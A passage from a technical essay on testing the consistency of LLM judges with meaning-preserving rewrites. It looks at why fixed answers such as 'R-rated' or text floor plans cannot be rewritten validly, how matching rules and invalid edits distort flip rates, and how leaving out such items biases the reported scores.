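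The perfect score for formatting edits could mislead a builder in the opposite direction. Those edits include doubling some spaces between words, replacing runs of spaces with tabs, and breaking lines at a fixed width. They are harmless in a sentence about a quick brown fox, one of Tran's examples, but in the small floor plan a doubled space pushes the walls out of line, and a tab's width depends on the program that displays it. A judge that compares only the words would find the same three room labels and might approve the damaged plan.

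### Spacing edits in the Judge Reliability Harness

The RAND tool by Dev and colleagues also treats spacing edits as harmless. Its three format tests add or remove blank lines between paragraphs, insert clusters of extra spaces within lines, and indent lines.

Dev and colleagues ran the format tests on three benchmarks. Persuade consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS deal with harmful requests, and their judges mostly give yes-or-no answers. They selected ten responses from each benchmark, but the HarmBench scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that some HarmBench tests used fifteen responses. GPT-4o mini made the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. Human reviewers then accepted every edit without changes.

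The table gives the average score of four judges on each format test, in the order Dev and colleagues describe the tests. The last column is for responses that the judges saw again unedited.

| Benchmark | Blank lines | Extra spaces | Indentation | Identical copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Persuade | 35.0% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| HarmBench | 61.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS | 72.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

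These scores measure agreement with the expected grade, so they depend on accuracy as well as stability. A judge that gives an essay a 3 both before and after an edit is stable, but it fails the test if the expected grade is 4. This is how judges could score only 37.5% on identical copies of the Persuade essays. They scored higher than that on two of the three format tests, so the low Persuade scores are poor evidence that layout disrupts their grading.

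The evidence is better on HarmBench, where all three format tests scored about 7 to 18 points below the identical copies. On FORTRESS the gap was about 1 to 11 points. But with only ten responses and four judges, one changed verdict moves an average by 2.5 points.

Treating layout as irrelevant is reasonable for these benchmarks, because whether a reply is harmful doesn't depend on its indentation. Essays are slightly less clear, since paragraphing can be part of good writing. For structured responses, the same layout edit can be harmless in one format and destructive in another. The next table assumes that the edits stay outside quoted strings and that the instruction has no spacing rules.

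| Edit | Text floor plan | JSON | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line between two lines | Breaks the side walls | Harmless | Harmless |
| Extra spaces within a line | Pushes walls out of line | Harmless | Harmless |
| Extra indent on one line | Pushes walls out of line | Harmless | Usually changes or breaks the program |
| Same indent on every line | Harmless | Harmless | Breaks the program |

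If a tester applies the extra-spaces test to a sound floor plan, the added spaces break a wall and the correct label for enclosure changes from yes to no. The test then penalizes a judge for correctly marking the plan as not enclosed. The harness lets human reviewers reject an edit before it reaches the judge, but to catch this error they would need to check the edited response against each of its constraints. A quick reading would miss the error because the words are all still there.

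## Answers that must be one fixed word or value

A floor plan gives an editor walls, labels and spacing to work with. In the other example of an infeasible perturbation that Lee and colleagues give, the whole response is one word. The instruction describes a video game with blood, dismemberment, a decapitation and swearing, and asks for its rating from the ESRB, the board that rates games in North America. The model must first decide whether the content is R-rated. If it is, the model should output "R-rated" and then explain the rating in no more than 50 characters, without emotion. (R is really a film rating, and the ESRB's nearest label is M, for Mature.)

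The response is only "R-rated", and its labels are yes, yes, no, no, no. The decision is correct and the required label is there, but the explanation is missing. The annotation rules count anything missing as a "no", so all three constraints on the explanation fail, including two that a missing explanation might seem to meet because it has zero characters and no emotion.

### Trying each change to "R-rated"

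The table shows how the labels would change if an editor replaced the word or added to it, reading the second constraint strictly.

| Response | Correct decision | Uses "R-rated" | Has an explanation | Within 50 characters | No emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-rated | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rated R | yes | no | no | no | no |
| R-rated. Contains gore and strong language. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
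| R-rated. What a truly disgusting, sickening bloodbath of a game! | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Replacing the answer with a synonym keeps the decision but loses the required label. A single word or value has no parts to reorganize. Adding a short, neutral explanation satisfies three constraints that must stay violated. The explanation in the last row is deliberately bad, at 55 characters and far from neutral, but adding it still changes a label because an explanation now exists.

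An editor could instead add words that explain nothing, as in "R-rated. Thanks for asking." A lenient annotator would probably keep all five labels, but neither of the benchmark's operators allows new content.

The response is hard to rewrite because it contains only the required label, though the instruction never asked for a one-word answer. If the model had written "R-rated. Contains gore and strong language.", an editor could change "Contains" to "Includes" without affecting any label. Longer words would fit too, since the explanation has only 34 characters. A wrong rating could also be reworded. For example, "Teen" could become "T for Teen", since both would get a "no" on every constraint.

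### Four ways to compare short answers

Lee and colleagues excluded the item because the response "must remain exactly R-rated". The constraint is only that the model responds with "R-rated", and a lenient annotator might accept "Rated R". How much a short answer can be reworded depends on the rule for comparing it with the expected answer.

An exact match requires every character to be the same. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and testing tools, offers an exact-match metric with options to ignore capitalisation and punctuation, both off by default. A normalised match standardises both texts before comparing them. For example, the evaluation script Hugging Face hosts for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, converts text to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the".

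An alias list contains other acceptable forms of the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model might shorten to "FBI" or "F.B.I." In a match by meaning, a person or a language model decides whether two answers are equivalent. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes replacing multiple-choice tests with this method. The tested model answers without seeing the options, and a second model compares its answer with the reference.

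For each rule, the next table gives one rewrite that the rule would accept. "Paris" answers the question of which city hosted the 2024 Olympics, and the aliases are invented.

| Rule | R-rated | Paris | 1/2 | option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | None | None | None |
| Normalised match (SQuAD script) | r-rated | PARIS | 1/2. | Option B |
| Alias list | Rated R | Paris, France | 0.5 | B |
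| Match by meaning | Restricted | The French capital | 50% | The second option |

Exact match allows no rewriting. Normalised match allows only changes such as case and punctuation, which a tester may consider too slight to count. Real rewording is possible only under one of the last two rules.

Normalising can also make answers match when they should not. The SQuAD script turns "1/2" into "12", so it would accept either answer for the other. It also reduces "option A" to "option", because it treats the "A" as an article. These errors matter less for SQuAD, where most answers are phrases from a passage. The scoring program for VisualQA, a benchmark of questions about images, replaces most punctuation with a space, according to the benchmark's *Results Format Overview*. It would therefore match "R-rated" with "R rated", which the SQuAD script would not, and it would keep "1/2" separate from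 "12".

Matching by meaning has to take the question into account. "The French capital" is a good answer to the question about the Olympics but a useless answer to "What is the capital of France?"

One label vector can also involve two rules. In the game-rating example, the first constraint is about the decision, which "Rated R" also conveys, while the second is about a particular string. A valid rewrite must keep both labels, so the stricter rule determines what the editor can change.

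### Which short answers have valid variants

Many numbers can be written in more than one exact form, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". An instruction to give a fraction in lowest terms can remove this choice, because it rules out both 0.5 and 2/4.

Some numbers, such as 1/3, have no exact finite decimal form, so 0.33 is acceptable only if the rule permits rounding. The grading prompt for science problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) permits it, treating 6.69 as a match for 6.7. Such tolerance can also let wrong answers through. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. The checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer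 when it was lower.

A name can have aliases, and an unordered pair can be written in either order. If an equation has the solutions 2 and 3, "3 and 2" is just as correct. But swapping the coordinates of the point (2, 3) gives a different point, so the answer would be wrong.

Other short answers have no acceptable variants. If an instruction requires the label "R-rated", or a single capital letter as the reply, the task requires that exact string. A password-like token such as "7F-q2X" is even stricter, because changing the case of one letter makes it a different token. The SQuAD script would reduce this token to "7fq2x" before comparing answers, so it would accept many incorrect versions.

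Whether a multiple-choice answer can be rewritten depends on the instruction and the grader. Most people would accept the text of option B in place of the letter unless the instruction required the letter, but grading programs often don't. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and mentions option text given in place of a letter as one source of disagreement. A tester can also keep the letter and reword the option in the question, as *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does, but that changes the instruction rather than the response.

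Xin's audit dealt with these differences by recording which kinds of variant each checker is supposed to handle, and counting a rejection as an error only when the variant was one of them. Xin treated adding a unit to a number, or putting "The answer is" in front of it, as a question of specification. Xin says these assignments are judgement calls, and published them so others could dispute them. A benchmark builder could do the same for each constraint before deciding that an answer has no valid rewrite.

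### How often graders reject correct answers

Even when the right rule is clear, a program can misapply it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions.

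Huang and colleagues measured the first kind of error in mathematics. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four datasets and used GPT-4o to decide which were correct, after checking its judgments against human judgments on 1,000 examples. They ran three rule-based checkers on part of the collection. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average.

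In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied about 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. The responses came from a small DeepSeek model answering problems from a large mathematics dataset. Two other language models graded them again and agreed that about 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The team checked 200 of these by hand and found only one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were answers containing ordinary words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

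Huang and colleagues give the share of correct answers that the checkers rejected, while Xu and colleagues give the share of rejected answers that were correct. The two percentages are easy to confuse, but they are compatible. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and a checker rejects 14% of those, or about 11, along with all 20 wrong answers, then about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

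An answer in words can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, gave 10,000 SQuAD questions to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions that had an answer in the passage, 888 of Claude's answers and 599 of Gemini's failed the normalised match. An OpenAI model compared these failed answers with the references and rated 35.5% of Claude's and 41.2% of Gemini's as equivalent or nearly so. When given the passage and the question but not the references, it accepted 95.3% and 94.0% of them.

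If this judge is right, most of the unmatched answers were correct but said a little more or less than the reference. The study has no human grades to confirm this, but the result suggests that an editor can change an answer much more when it only has to be correct than when it has to be equivalent to the reference.

The scoring rule can also affect which model scores higher. Gemini led Claude by 86.66 to 85.21 on normalised match, but Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67 when Sekharan and colleagues added the judge's scores for equivalence. The reversal depends on partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference. If only equivalent and nearly equivalent answers earned credit, Gemini would still lead, by about 89.1 to 88.4.

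*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes human grades for 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any response containing a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. Some of the misses came from references that were incomplete or partly wrong, so differences in wording don't explain all of them.

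The choice of rule hardly matters for whole numbers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a rule-based grader and a GPT-5 judge agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 attempts at problems with integer answers. The rules were less reliable at finding the answer, succeeding in only 74.1% of all attempts at those problems.

### Typos and missing punctuation

A tester who cannot reword a short answer can still misspell it. Anyone can easily add typos to a text or remove its punctuation, and in a long response these changes usually leave the meaning clear.

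In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) perturbed 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift and asks which of them lacked stamina. The judge has to decide whether the response points to the first person, the second or neither. One rule adds typos to randomly chosen words of at least three characters by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapping two adjacent letters or deleting a letter. Another rule deletes punctuation such as full stops and commas and sometimes puts the text in lower case. Ryu and colleagues designed all their rules to leave the content unchanged.

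When each word had a 30% chance of a typo, Gemma 4 12B changed 1.2% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7%. Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times, and in the opposite direction only twice. Its other changes were from one person to the other. Removing punctuation at the same setting changed only 0.7% of Gemma's verdicts and 4.3% of Llama's.

Ryu and colleagues assumed that the damaged responses kept their meaning and did not have people check. The assumption is reasonable for most of the responses. Even when the rule damages every eligible word, a reader can use the surrounding words to make out "Unfortunatepy, we don'r tave an informatiom".

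A one-word answer has no surrounding words. R sits between E and T on a standard English keyboard, so a single slip can turn "R-rated" into "E-rated" or "T-rated", the ESRB ratings for games suitable for everyone and for teenagers. "Paris" can become "Paros", a Greek island, and deleting the slash turns "1/2" into "12". The rule skips words as short as "B", so it can damage only the first word of "option B" and does nothing when the whole answer is "B".

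Under exact match, even a typo that leaves the answer recognisable changes the correct grade. "R-ratde" isn't the required string, so the second constraint should go from yes to no, and the typo is no use in an invariance test. If answers are matched by meaning, "R-ratde" could keep its label but "E-rated" could not, so a person would have to check each typo.

### Is an added space or full stop enough?

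A tester might object that this problem is small, because adding a full stop or a space to "R-rated" produces a new text that almost anyone would grade the same. If either edit counts as a perturbation, every short answer can be perturbed.

The objection fails under exact match, because the extra character changes the correct label. If the rule is more tolerant, the label stays the same and the test is worth running. Two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used checker for mathematics, accepted "\frac{1}{2}" (LaTeX for 1/2) but rejected it with a full stop after it. In the checker's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the errors that Xin counted. Cleaning up the text before comparing it would easily fix most of these.

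But adding a full stop tests how well a grader handles stray characters, which is a different ability from recognising the same answer in other words. Xin's results show that a checker can have either ability without the other. The default configuration of Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 fractions that were not in lowest terms, but rejected 37.2% of the variants that changed only whitespace or punctuation. A simpler checker, which cleans up two strings and compares them, rejected only 4.4% of the whitespace and punctuation variants but 25.4% of the conversions between fractions and decimals. Which checker seems better therefore depends on whether the tester changes the punctuation or the form of the number.

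Those are rule-based programs, and a language model is less likely to misread an answer because of a full stop. Parsing errors can still distort an LLM judge's results, because a program has to read the judge's reply. Lee and colleagues therefore report inconsistency both with and without the replies that their program could not read. When they changed the layout of the judging prompt, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had an inconsistency rate of 27.6% with the unreadable replies and 10.5% without them, so most of its apparent inconsistency came from the format of its replies.

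A builder who adds a full stop to "R-rated" should likewise report the result separately, as tolerance of stray punctuation. Averaging it with the paraphrase results would count the judge as stable under rewording on an item that nobody reworded.

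## How rewrites are generated, checked and rejected

A person can try every plausible change to "R-rated" in a few minutes, but to rewrite a whole benchmark, builders usually have a language model propose the changes and then check its output. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the candidates and human annotators check them.

### What the generator sees

The annotators label the original response first, so the generator doesn't have to grade anything. Its prompt contains the instruction, the response and three lists of the constraints that the response satisfies, partly satisfies and violates. Each list comes with an order to keep its constraints that way. For the response about the pond and the fox, the first list would contain the demands for two sentences and correct grammar, the second would be empty, and the third would contain the ban on the letter "e".

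The generator must return only the new text, or NO_SAFE_PERTURBATION if no safe rewrite is possible. One version of the prompt asks for a local paraphrase and another for a structural reorganization.

The list of violated constraints is useful because a model may well repair a flawed text when rewriting it. But the prompt includes only the labels, not the annotators' reasons for them. For the floor plan, the label shows that the outer walls fail to enclose everything, but the generator has to find the gap itself. When a constraint is labelled partial, the generator has to infer which part the annotators found missing to leave it out reliably.

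### The human check

Annotators then check each rewrite against the label vector and reject it if any label has changed. Lee and colleagues tell them to judge each constraint separately, not to fill in anything the response leaves out, and to give no credit for general fluency.

Three annotators graded the same 10% of the items to test how consistently people apply the labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.93 for the three pairs of annotators. That is high, but it covers only the labels of the original responses. Lee and colleagues don't report kappa for decisions to accept or reject a rewrite, or say how many people checked each rewrite.

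An annotator who can see the old labels may accept them too readily. Labelling every rewrite from scratch would avoid this, but some valid rewrites would then be rejected because of ordinary disagreement between annotators. If a second annotator gave each constraint the same label as the first 97% of the time, all the labels for a response with the benchmark's average of 4.63 constraints would match only about 87% of the time, even if the response were unchanged.

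### How many rewrites survived

With one paraphrase and one reorganization for each of the 141 responses, there were 282 candidates. The annotators kept 201 of them, or 71.3%.

| Split | Average instruction length | Paraphrases kept | Reorganizations kept | All kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 39 words | 33 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 68 of 96 (70.8%) |
| Hard | 60 words | 42 of 52 | 32 of 52 | 74 of 104 (71.2%) |
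| Complex | 228 words | 32 of 41 | 27 of 41 | 59 of 82 (72.0%) |
| Total | 102 words | 107 of 141 (75.9%) | 94 of 141 (66.7%) | 201 of 282 (71.3%) |

Instructions in the hard split are almost six times as long as those in the easy split, yet their rewrites were kept slightly more often. From the easy to the hard split, the share of paraphrases kept rose from 69% to 81%, while the share of reorganizations kept fell from 73% to 62%. Longer answers may give a paraphrase more words to change and a reorganization more required order to preserve. With only about 50 items in each split, the differences could also be due to chance.

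Lee and colleagues don't say how many of the 81 exclusions were infeasible. They say "most", which implies at least 41, so infeasible cases make up between 15% and 29% of all candidates. The other exclusions may be failed attempts to rewrite responses that did have a valid rewrite.

They also don't report how often GPT-5 mini declined, so it's hard to tell how well the prompt worked. If it declined 60 times, the annotators rejected only 21 of the texts it wrote. If it never declined, they rejected 81, more than a quarter of its output.

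The number of responses left with no rewrite is also missing, but it can be bounded from the table. In the easy split, 15 responses lost their paraphrase and 13 lost their reorganization, so at most 13 lost both. The limits are 10 in the hard split and 9 in the complex split, for a maximum of 32 out of 141. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 11 responses would have lost both. The true number is probably higher, because a response that is hard to reword is often hard to rearrange too.

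Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) do report this figure in *TrustDABench*, for a different kind of test. They change spreadsheets and other data files without changing the correct answers to questions about them, for example by reordering columns or converting units. At least one such change was available for 152 of 226 questions (67.3%) from one source and 221 of 257 (86.0%) from the other. They let the number of changes differ between types of change, because equal numbers would have required invalid or unnatural changes to many files.

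### How often other teams' edits were invalid

Other estimates of how often automatic edits are invalid run from well under 1% to about half.

The lowest failure rate comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026). *Brittlebench* altered the questions in existing benchmarks to test whether models would still answer them correctly. An edit was valid if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, merged words or split words and found five failures, or 0.2%. The failures involved words that the question's logic depended on. For instance, splitting "greater than" can change a comparison, and deleting "of" can make a quantity ambiguous.

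The true rate may be higher. Three experts checked a smaller sample of the same kinds of edit, and their judgments matched GPT-5's 94.0% of the time. If GPT-5 passed nearly everything in that sample too, most of the disagreements were over edits that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. Some of those cases were probably debatable, since the experts agreed with each other only 89.2% of the time.

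Those 2,400 questions contain no paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases separately, and three annotators rated their quality from 1 to 5, giving a 4 or 5 about 98% of the time. A paraphrase rated 4 may have a small flaw, which rarely matters in an ordinary question but can change the label of an exact constraint.

Cho and colleagues checked only tests that the language models had failed. They report about 60% genuine faults among 937 violations in the introduction, but 62% among 967 in the results section. The second total fits their sampling plan better, since three violations for each combination of model, task and relation would make 972.

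Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One typo changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms occurred when the program comparing the outputs missed that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". A judge that must answer yes, partial or no avoids this second problem.

Rerunning a failed test doesn't expose a faulty rewrite. Cho and colleagues reran each failed test until it had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty input changes, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. Each run uses the same altered text, and a model that responds to a real change in it will tend to keep doing so. A builder who trusts only repeatable failures may therefore end up with a larger share of invalid rewrites.

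Older programs for attacking text classifiers often changed the meaning of the text they edited. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether such edits preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. The two programs they studied averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One program's average rose to about 4 under the stricter rules that sharply reduced its success rate.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, had crowd workers label 5,581 texts altered by twelve attack methods. Their labels matched the original for 67.6% of the texts overall, including about 81% of the abusive comments but only 48 to 52% of the texts expressing an opinion. One method changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier switched its label from negative to positive, which counted as a successful attack even though the new label was correct.

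| Source | Texts in the sample | What had to stay the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | All candidate rewrites | Every constraint's label | 28.7% excluded |
| Romanou and colleagues | Edited questions, whatever the model answered | The correct answer | 0.2% invalid |
| Cho and colleagues | Only tests that the model failed | The condition set by each relation | About 40% false alarms |
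| Morris and colleagues | Only texts that fooled a classifier | The meaning | Average ratings of 3.28 and 2.70 out of 5 |
| Asthana and colleagues | Only texts that fooled a classifier | The sentiment or abuse label | 32.4% changed |

These results are not directly comparable. The last three rows cover only cases in which a system's output had changed or broken a rule. An edit that changes the correct answer is more likely to end up in such a sample than a harmless one, so invalid edits look more common than they are. In the study by Cho and colleagues, 18% of all tests failed. If about 38% of those failures were false alarms, only about 7% of all tests produced one.

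The figure for Lee and colleagues covers what the annotators removed, and it may include cases in which the generator wrote nothing. The scores depend on how many of the 201 rewrites the annotators kept are invalid, and nobody has published an estimate of that number.

### The effect of an invalid rewrite on a judge's score

Let e be the share of rewrites that are invalid. Let f be the judge's flip rate on valid rewrites, meaning how often it changes a verdict that it should have kept. Let d be how often it changes its verdict when the correct label really has changed. The benchmark then measures a flip rate of

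(1 − e)f + ed

The first term measures real instability. The second measures justified changes that the benchmark counts as instability because it treats every rewrite as valid. A perfect judge, with f = 0 and d = 1, would get a flip rate of e instead of zero.

Invalid rewrites penalize attentive judges more than inattentive ones. Suppose judge A has f = 0.04 and d = 0.9, while judge B has f = 0.06 and d = 0.3, so judge A is better on both.

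| Invalid rewrites (e) | Judge A's measured flip rate | Judge B's measured flip rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 8.4% |

The less stable judge looks better once more than about 3.2% of the rewrites are invalid. At 5%, more than half of judge A's measured flips are correct reactions to invalid rewrites. Most of a good system's failures can therefore be false alarms even when 95% of the edits are valid, which helps explain how the low error rate that Romanou and colleagues report and the many false alarms that Cho and colleagues report can both be right.

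Lee and colleagues count changed verdicts for each constraint, so in their benchmark e is the share of labels that a rewrite has changed. This can be much lower than the share of invalid rewrites. If 5% of the rewrites were invalid and each had one wrong label out of an average of 4.63, e would be only about 1.1%. The human check still matters, because if all 81 excluded candidates had stayed in and each had one wrong label, e would have been about 6%, enough to reverse the order of judges A and B.

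Their results also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong labels remain. If a rewrite changed the correct label and the annotators missed it, a judge that detected the change would switch from matching the gold label to contradicting it. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this switch on about 1.2% of the constraints in rewritten responses, and made the opposite switch more than twice as often. It had matched about 86% of the labels before the rewrites. If it detects at least half of all real changes, at most about 2.7% of the labels would be wrong, even if every switch in the 1.2% reflects a real change.

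A builder who knows e and d can recover the true flip rate by subtracting e × d from the measured rate, then dividing by 1 − e. The builder can estimate d with directional tests and e by rechecking the surviving rewrites. For example, if a careful reader rechecks 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors, the builder can be 95% confident that e is below 3%.

### Human and model validators

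Lee and colleagues had about 1,300 labels to check across the 282 candidates, which a few people can manage. Larger projects often use a model instead, such as Hassell and colleagues' validation agent. Models can be too lenient or too strict. GPT-5 seems to have passed some edits that experts rejected, while the model in Tran's experiment gave low marks to valid schema rewrites.

Using a model to validate rewrites is especially risky when the benchmark tests judges. The invalid rewrites that remain are those whose changes the validator failed to detect. A judge built on a similar model will probably miss the same changes and keep its verdicts, so it will look stable. A more sensitive judge will detect them, change its verdicts and look unstable. Human validators also miss changes, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as a particular model.

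Using different models to write and check rewrites is safer. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the paraphrases in Romanou and colleagues. Its ratings matched the rounded average of the human ratings 83.3% of the time, but their rank correlation was only 0.45. Nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, so neither figure is much evidence of how well GPT-4o would spot a bad paraphrase.

Shi and colleagues used separate models to choose, make and validate the changes, and a program checked the edited files before they went to the validating model. Ten experts then shared the final review, and a change needed at least 90% of the votes to be kept. About 86% of the candidates were kept. The experts therefore apparently rejected about one in seven of the changes that the program and the model had passed, which is good evidence for keeping human review.

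It is less clear whether these checks are independent. Shi and colleagues say their validating model isn't given information about how a change was made, but the prompt they print for validating changes that make a question unanswerable includes the plan, the expected answer and a summary of the edit. The experts also saw the full history of each change and a model's response to it, which could have influenced their votes.

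A short program can check some constraints better than either kind of validator. It can count sentences or characters and find every use of a forbidden letter. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 101 of the 717 type labels concern particular words or numerical limits, and a program could check many of these before a person reads the rewrite.

Morris and colleagues warn against asking human validators whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when the texts differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. If the label records whether a text obeys a constraint, asking whether the two texts mean the same thing isn't enough either, since a good synonym can still contain a forbidden letter.

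### When the generator cannot decline

Cho and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt ends with "Only output the changed text, nothing else." This instruction is reasonable for most sentences, but a generator that follows it has to produce an invalid rewrite when given a fixed answer such as "R-rated".

Letting the generator decline can help as much as using a much better validator. Suppose 20 of 100 responses have no valid rewrite, and the generator writes a good one for each of the other 80. If it must also write something for the 20, and the validator catches 60% of the bad rewrites, 8 will get through and make up 9.1% of the 88 rewrites kept. A validator that caught 90% would let through only 2, or 2.4%. The weaker validator would also let through only 2 if the generator declined 15 of the 20 responses that have no valid rewrite.

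A generator can also decline to rewrite responses that are difficult but possible to rewrite. The benchmark then loses valid tests, but the remaining scores are still sound. An invalid rewrite is usually worse because it corrupts a score without any sign of the error.

Shi and colleagues try to limit both errors. Their prompt for making a question unanswerable allows the model that edits the files to switch to another target if the first doesn't work, and to reject the task only if no plan meets the operator's definition. The model must then name the condition that failed, so a person can check whether it rejected the task too soon. NO_SAFE_PERTURBATION doesn't include a reason, so a reviewer would have to work out from each response whether a rewrite was impossible.

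## What leaving out these cases does to the reported score

When annotators reject a rewrite, the judges never see it, so it cannot affect their scores. Lee and colleagues calculate a judge's inconsistency rate on rewritten responses as

CIR_resp = (Σᵢ Σ_{v ∈ Vᵢ} Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵥ) / (Σᵢ Σ_{v ∈ Vᵢ} mᵢ)

Here i runs over the 141 responses, Vᵢ is the set of rewrites of response i that the annotators kept, and mᵢ is the number of constraints on that response. The term uᵢⱼᵥ is 1 if the judge's verdict on constraint j changes between the original and rewrite v, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the number of changed verdicts divided by the number of comparisons.

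Both sums include only kept rewrites. A response with none adds zero to the top and bottom of the fraction, so it doesn't affect the rate, while a response with two counts twice. Suppose a benchmark contained only the pond response, the floor plan and "R-rated". The pond response has three constraints and two rewrites, which makes six comparisons. The other two have ten constraints between them and no rewrites. If a judge changed one verdict on the pond response, its rate would be 1/6, or 16.7%, regardless of its verdicts on the other two.

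Adding up the counts from all responses before calculating the rate hides the floor plan's omission. Calculating a separate rate for each response would reveal it, because the floor plan's rate would be 0/0.

In the real benchmark, between 60 and 92 of the 141 responses count twice and up to 32 don't count at all. Responses with more constraints also carry more weight. The published percentages imply 946 comparisons, but there would have been 1,306 if every response had two valid rewrites.

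Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed 38 of 946 verdicts, a rate of 4.02%. This rate covers only answers that the benchmark's builders managed to rewrite, so it doesn't measure how the models judge answers in general.

### Why the exclusions are not random

Leaving out items at random would make the rate less precise but wouldn't bias it. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, a simulation study of medical tests, states that analyzing only complete cases is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the data are missing completely at random.

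Responses that have a fixed layout, are close to a length limit or must contain exact words are more likely to be missing rewrites, so rewrites are not missing at random. These same features may also make a response easier or harder to judge.

Fixed answers may be easier to judge, since checking whether a response contains "R-rated" takes little interpretation. Lee and colleagues found that several commercial judges were least steady on constraints about faithfulness to a source, and suggest that surface checks are more stable. If the exclusions mostly remove surface checks, the reported rate is too high for the full set of answers.

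The two published examples of excluded responses don't look easy to grade. For "R-rated", a judge has to apply a 50-character limit to a missing explanation, and could easily grade it inconsistently. For the floor plan, it has to compare the positions of characters on different lines. If judges are less consistent on responses like these, the reported rate is too low.

We also can't tell from the types of constraint involved how leaving out these cases affects the score, because a single strict constraint excludes the whole response, along with its other constraints. Excluding the floor plan, for example, also removes the content question of whether the apartment has the right rooms.

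Scores can also go missing on the judge's side. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges on an AI dental hygiene coach, scoring each of 1,200 responses on seven criteria. One Qwen judge was missing 54 of its 8,400 scores, and 25 of those were for instruction following, about three times as many as an even spread would give. Rerunning the judge reproduced the same gaps, so they weren't random.

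Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on all 141 responses and also tried three alternative judging prompts on all of them. They could use these results to compare how consistent the judges were on responses with zero, one and two kept rewrites, but they don't report this comparison. If the judges were equally consistent on all three groups, there would be less reason to worry about the exclusions.

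Even that evidence would be indirect, since a judge's scores can stay stable when the prompt changes but shift when the response does. A more direct test would be to have skilled editors try again to rewrite a random sample of the excluded responses, then run the judges on any valid rewrites. This would only help where a valid rewrite exists.

Without either kind of evidence, nobody can say whether the reported rate is too high or too low for the full set of answers.

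### Missing values and undefined values

Clinical trials face a similar problem when patients die before their final assessment. In its trial guidance, the FDA (the US medicines regulator) distinguishes missing data from "data that do not exist". When a patient skips an appointment, their quality of life that week has a value that goes unrecorded, whereas after a patient dies there is no value to record.

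In *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) count deaths separately from missing scores in a trial of radiotherapy for advanced cancer. At eight weeks, 248 of the 686 patients had a quality-of-life score, 171 were alive without one, and 267 had died. A single count of 438 patients without a score would have combined two very different groups.

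The same distinction applies to rewrites. If a valid rewrite exists but nobody found it, the judge's verdict on it is missing, and a tester can calculate the lowest and highest rates that verdict could produce. If the response must be one exact string, no valid rewrite exists and the judge's stability under rewriting is undefined, so the claim should cover only responses that can be rewritten.

Counting every infeasible rewrite as a stable verdict would give these undefined cases a value, but it would also let a benchmark builder improve every judge's score just by adding more one-word answers. Trial analysts sometimes assign values to undefined cases, for example by giving patients who have died a quality-of-life score of zero. But death is a bad outcome for a patient, while an infeasible rewrite is neither a success nor a failure for the judge.

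#### The positivity condition

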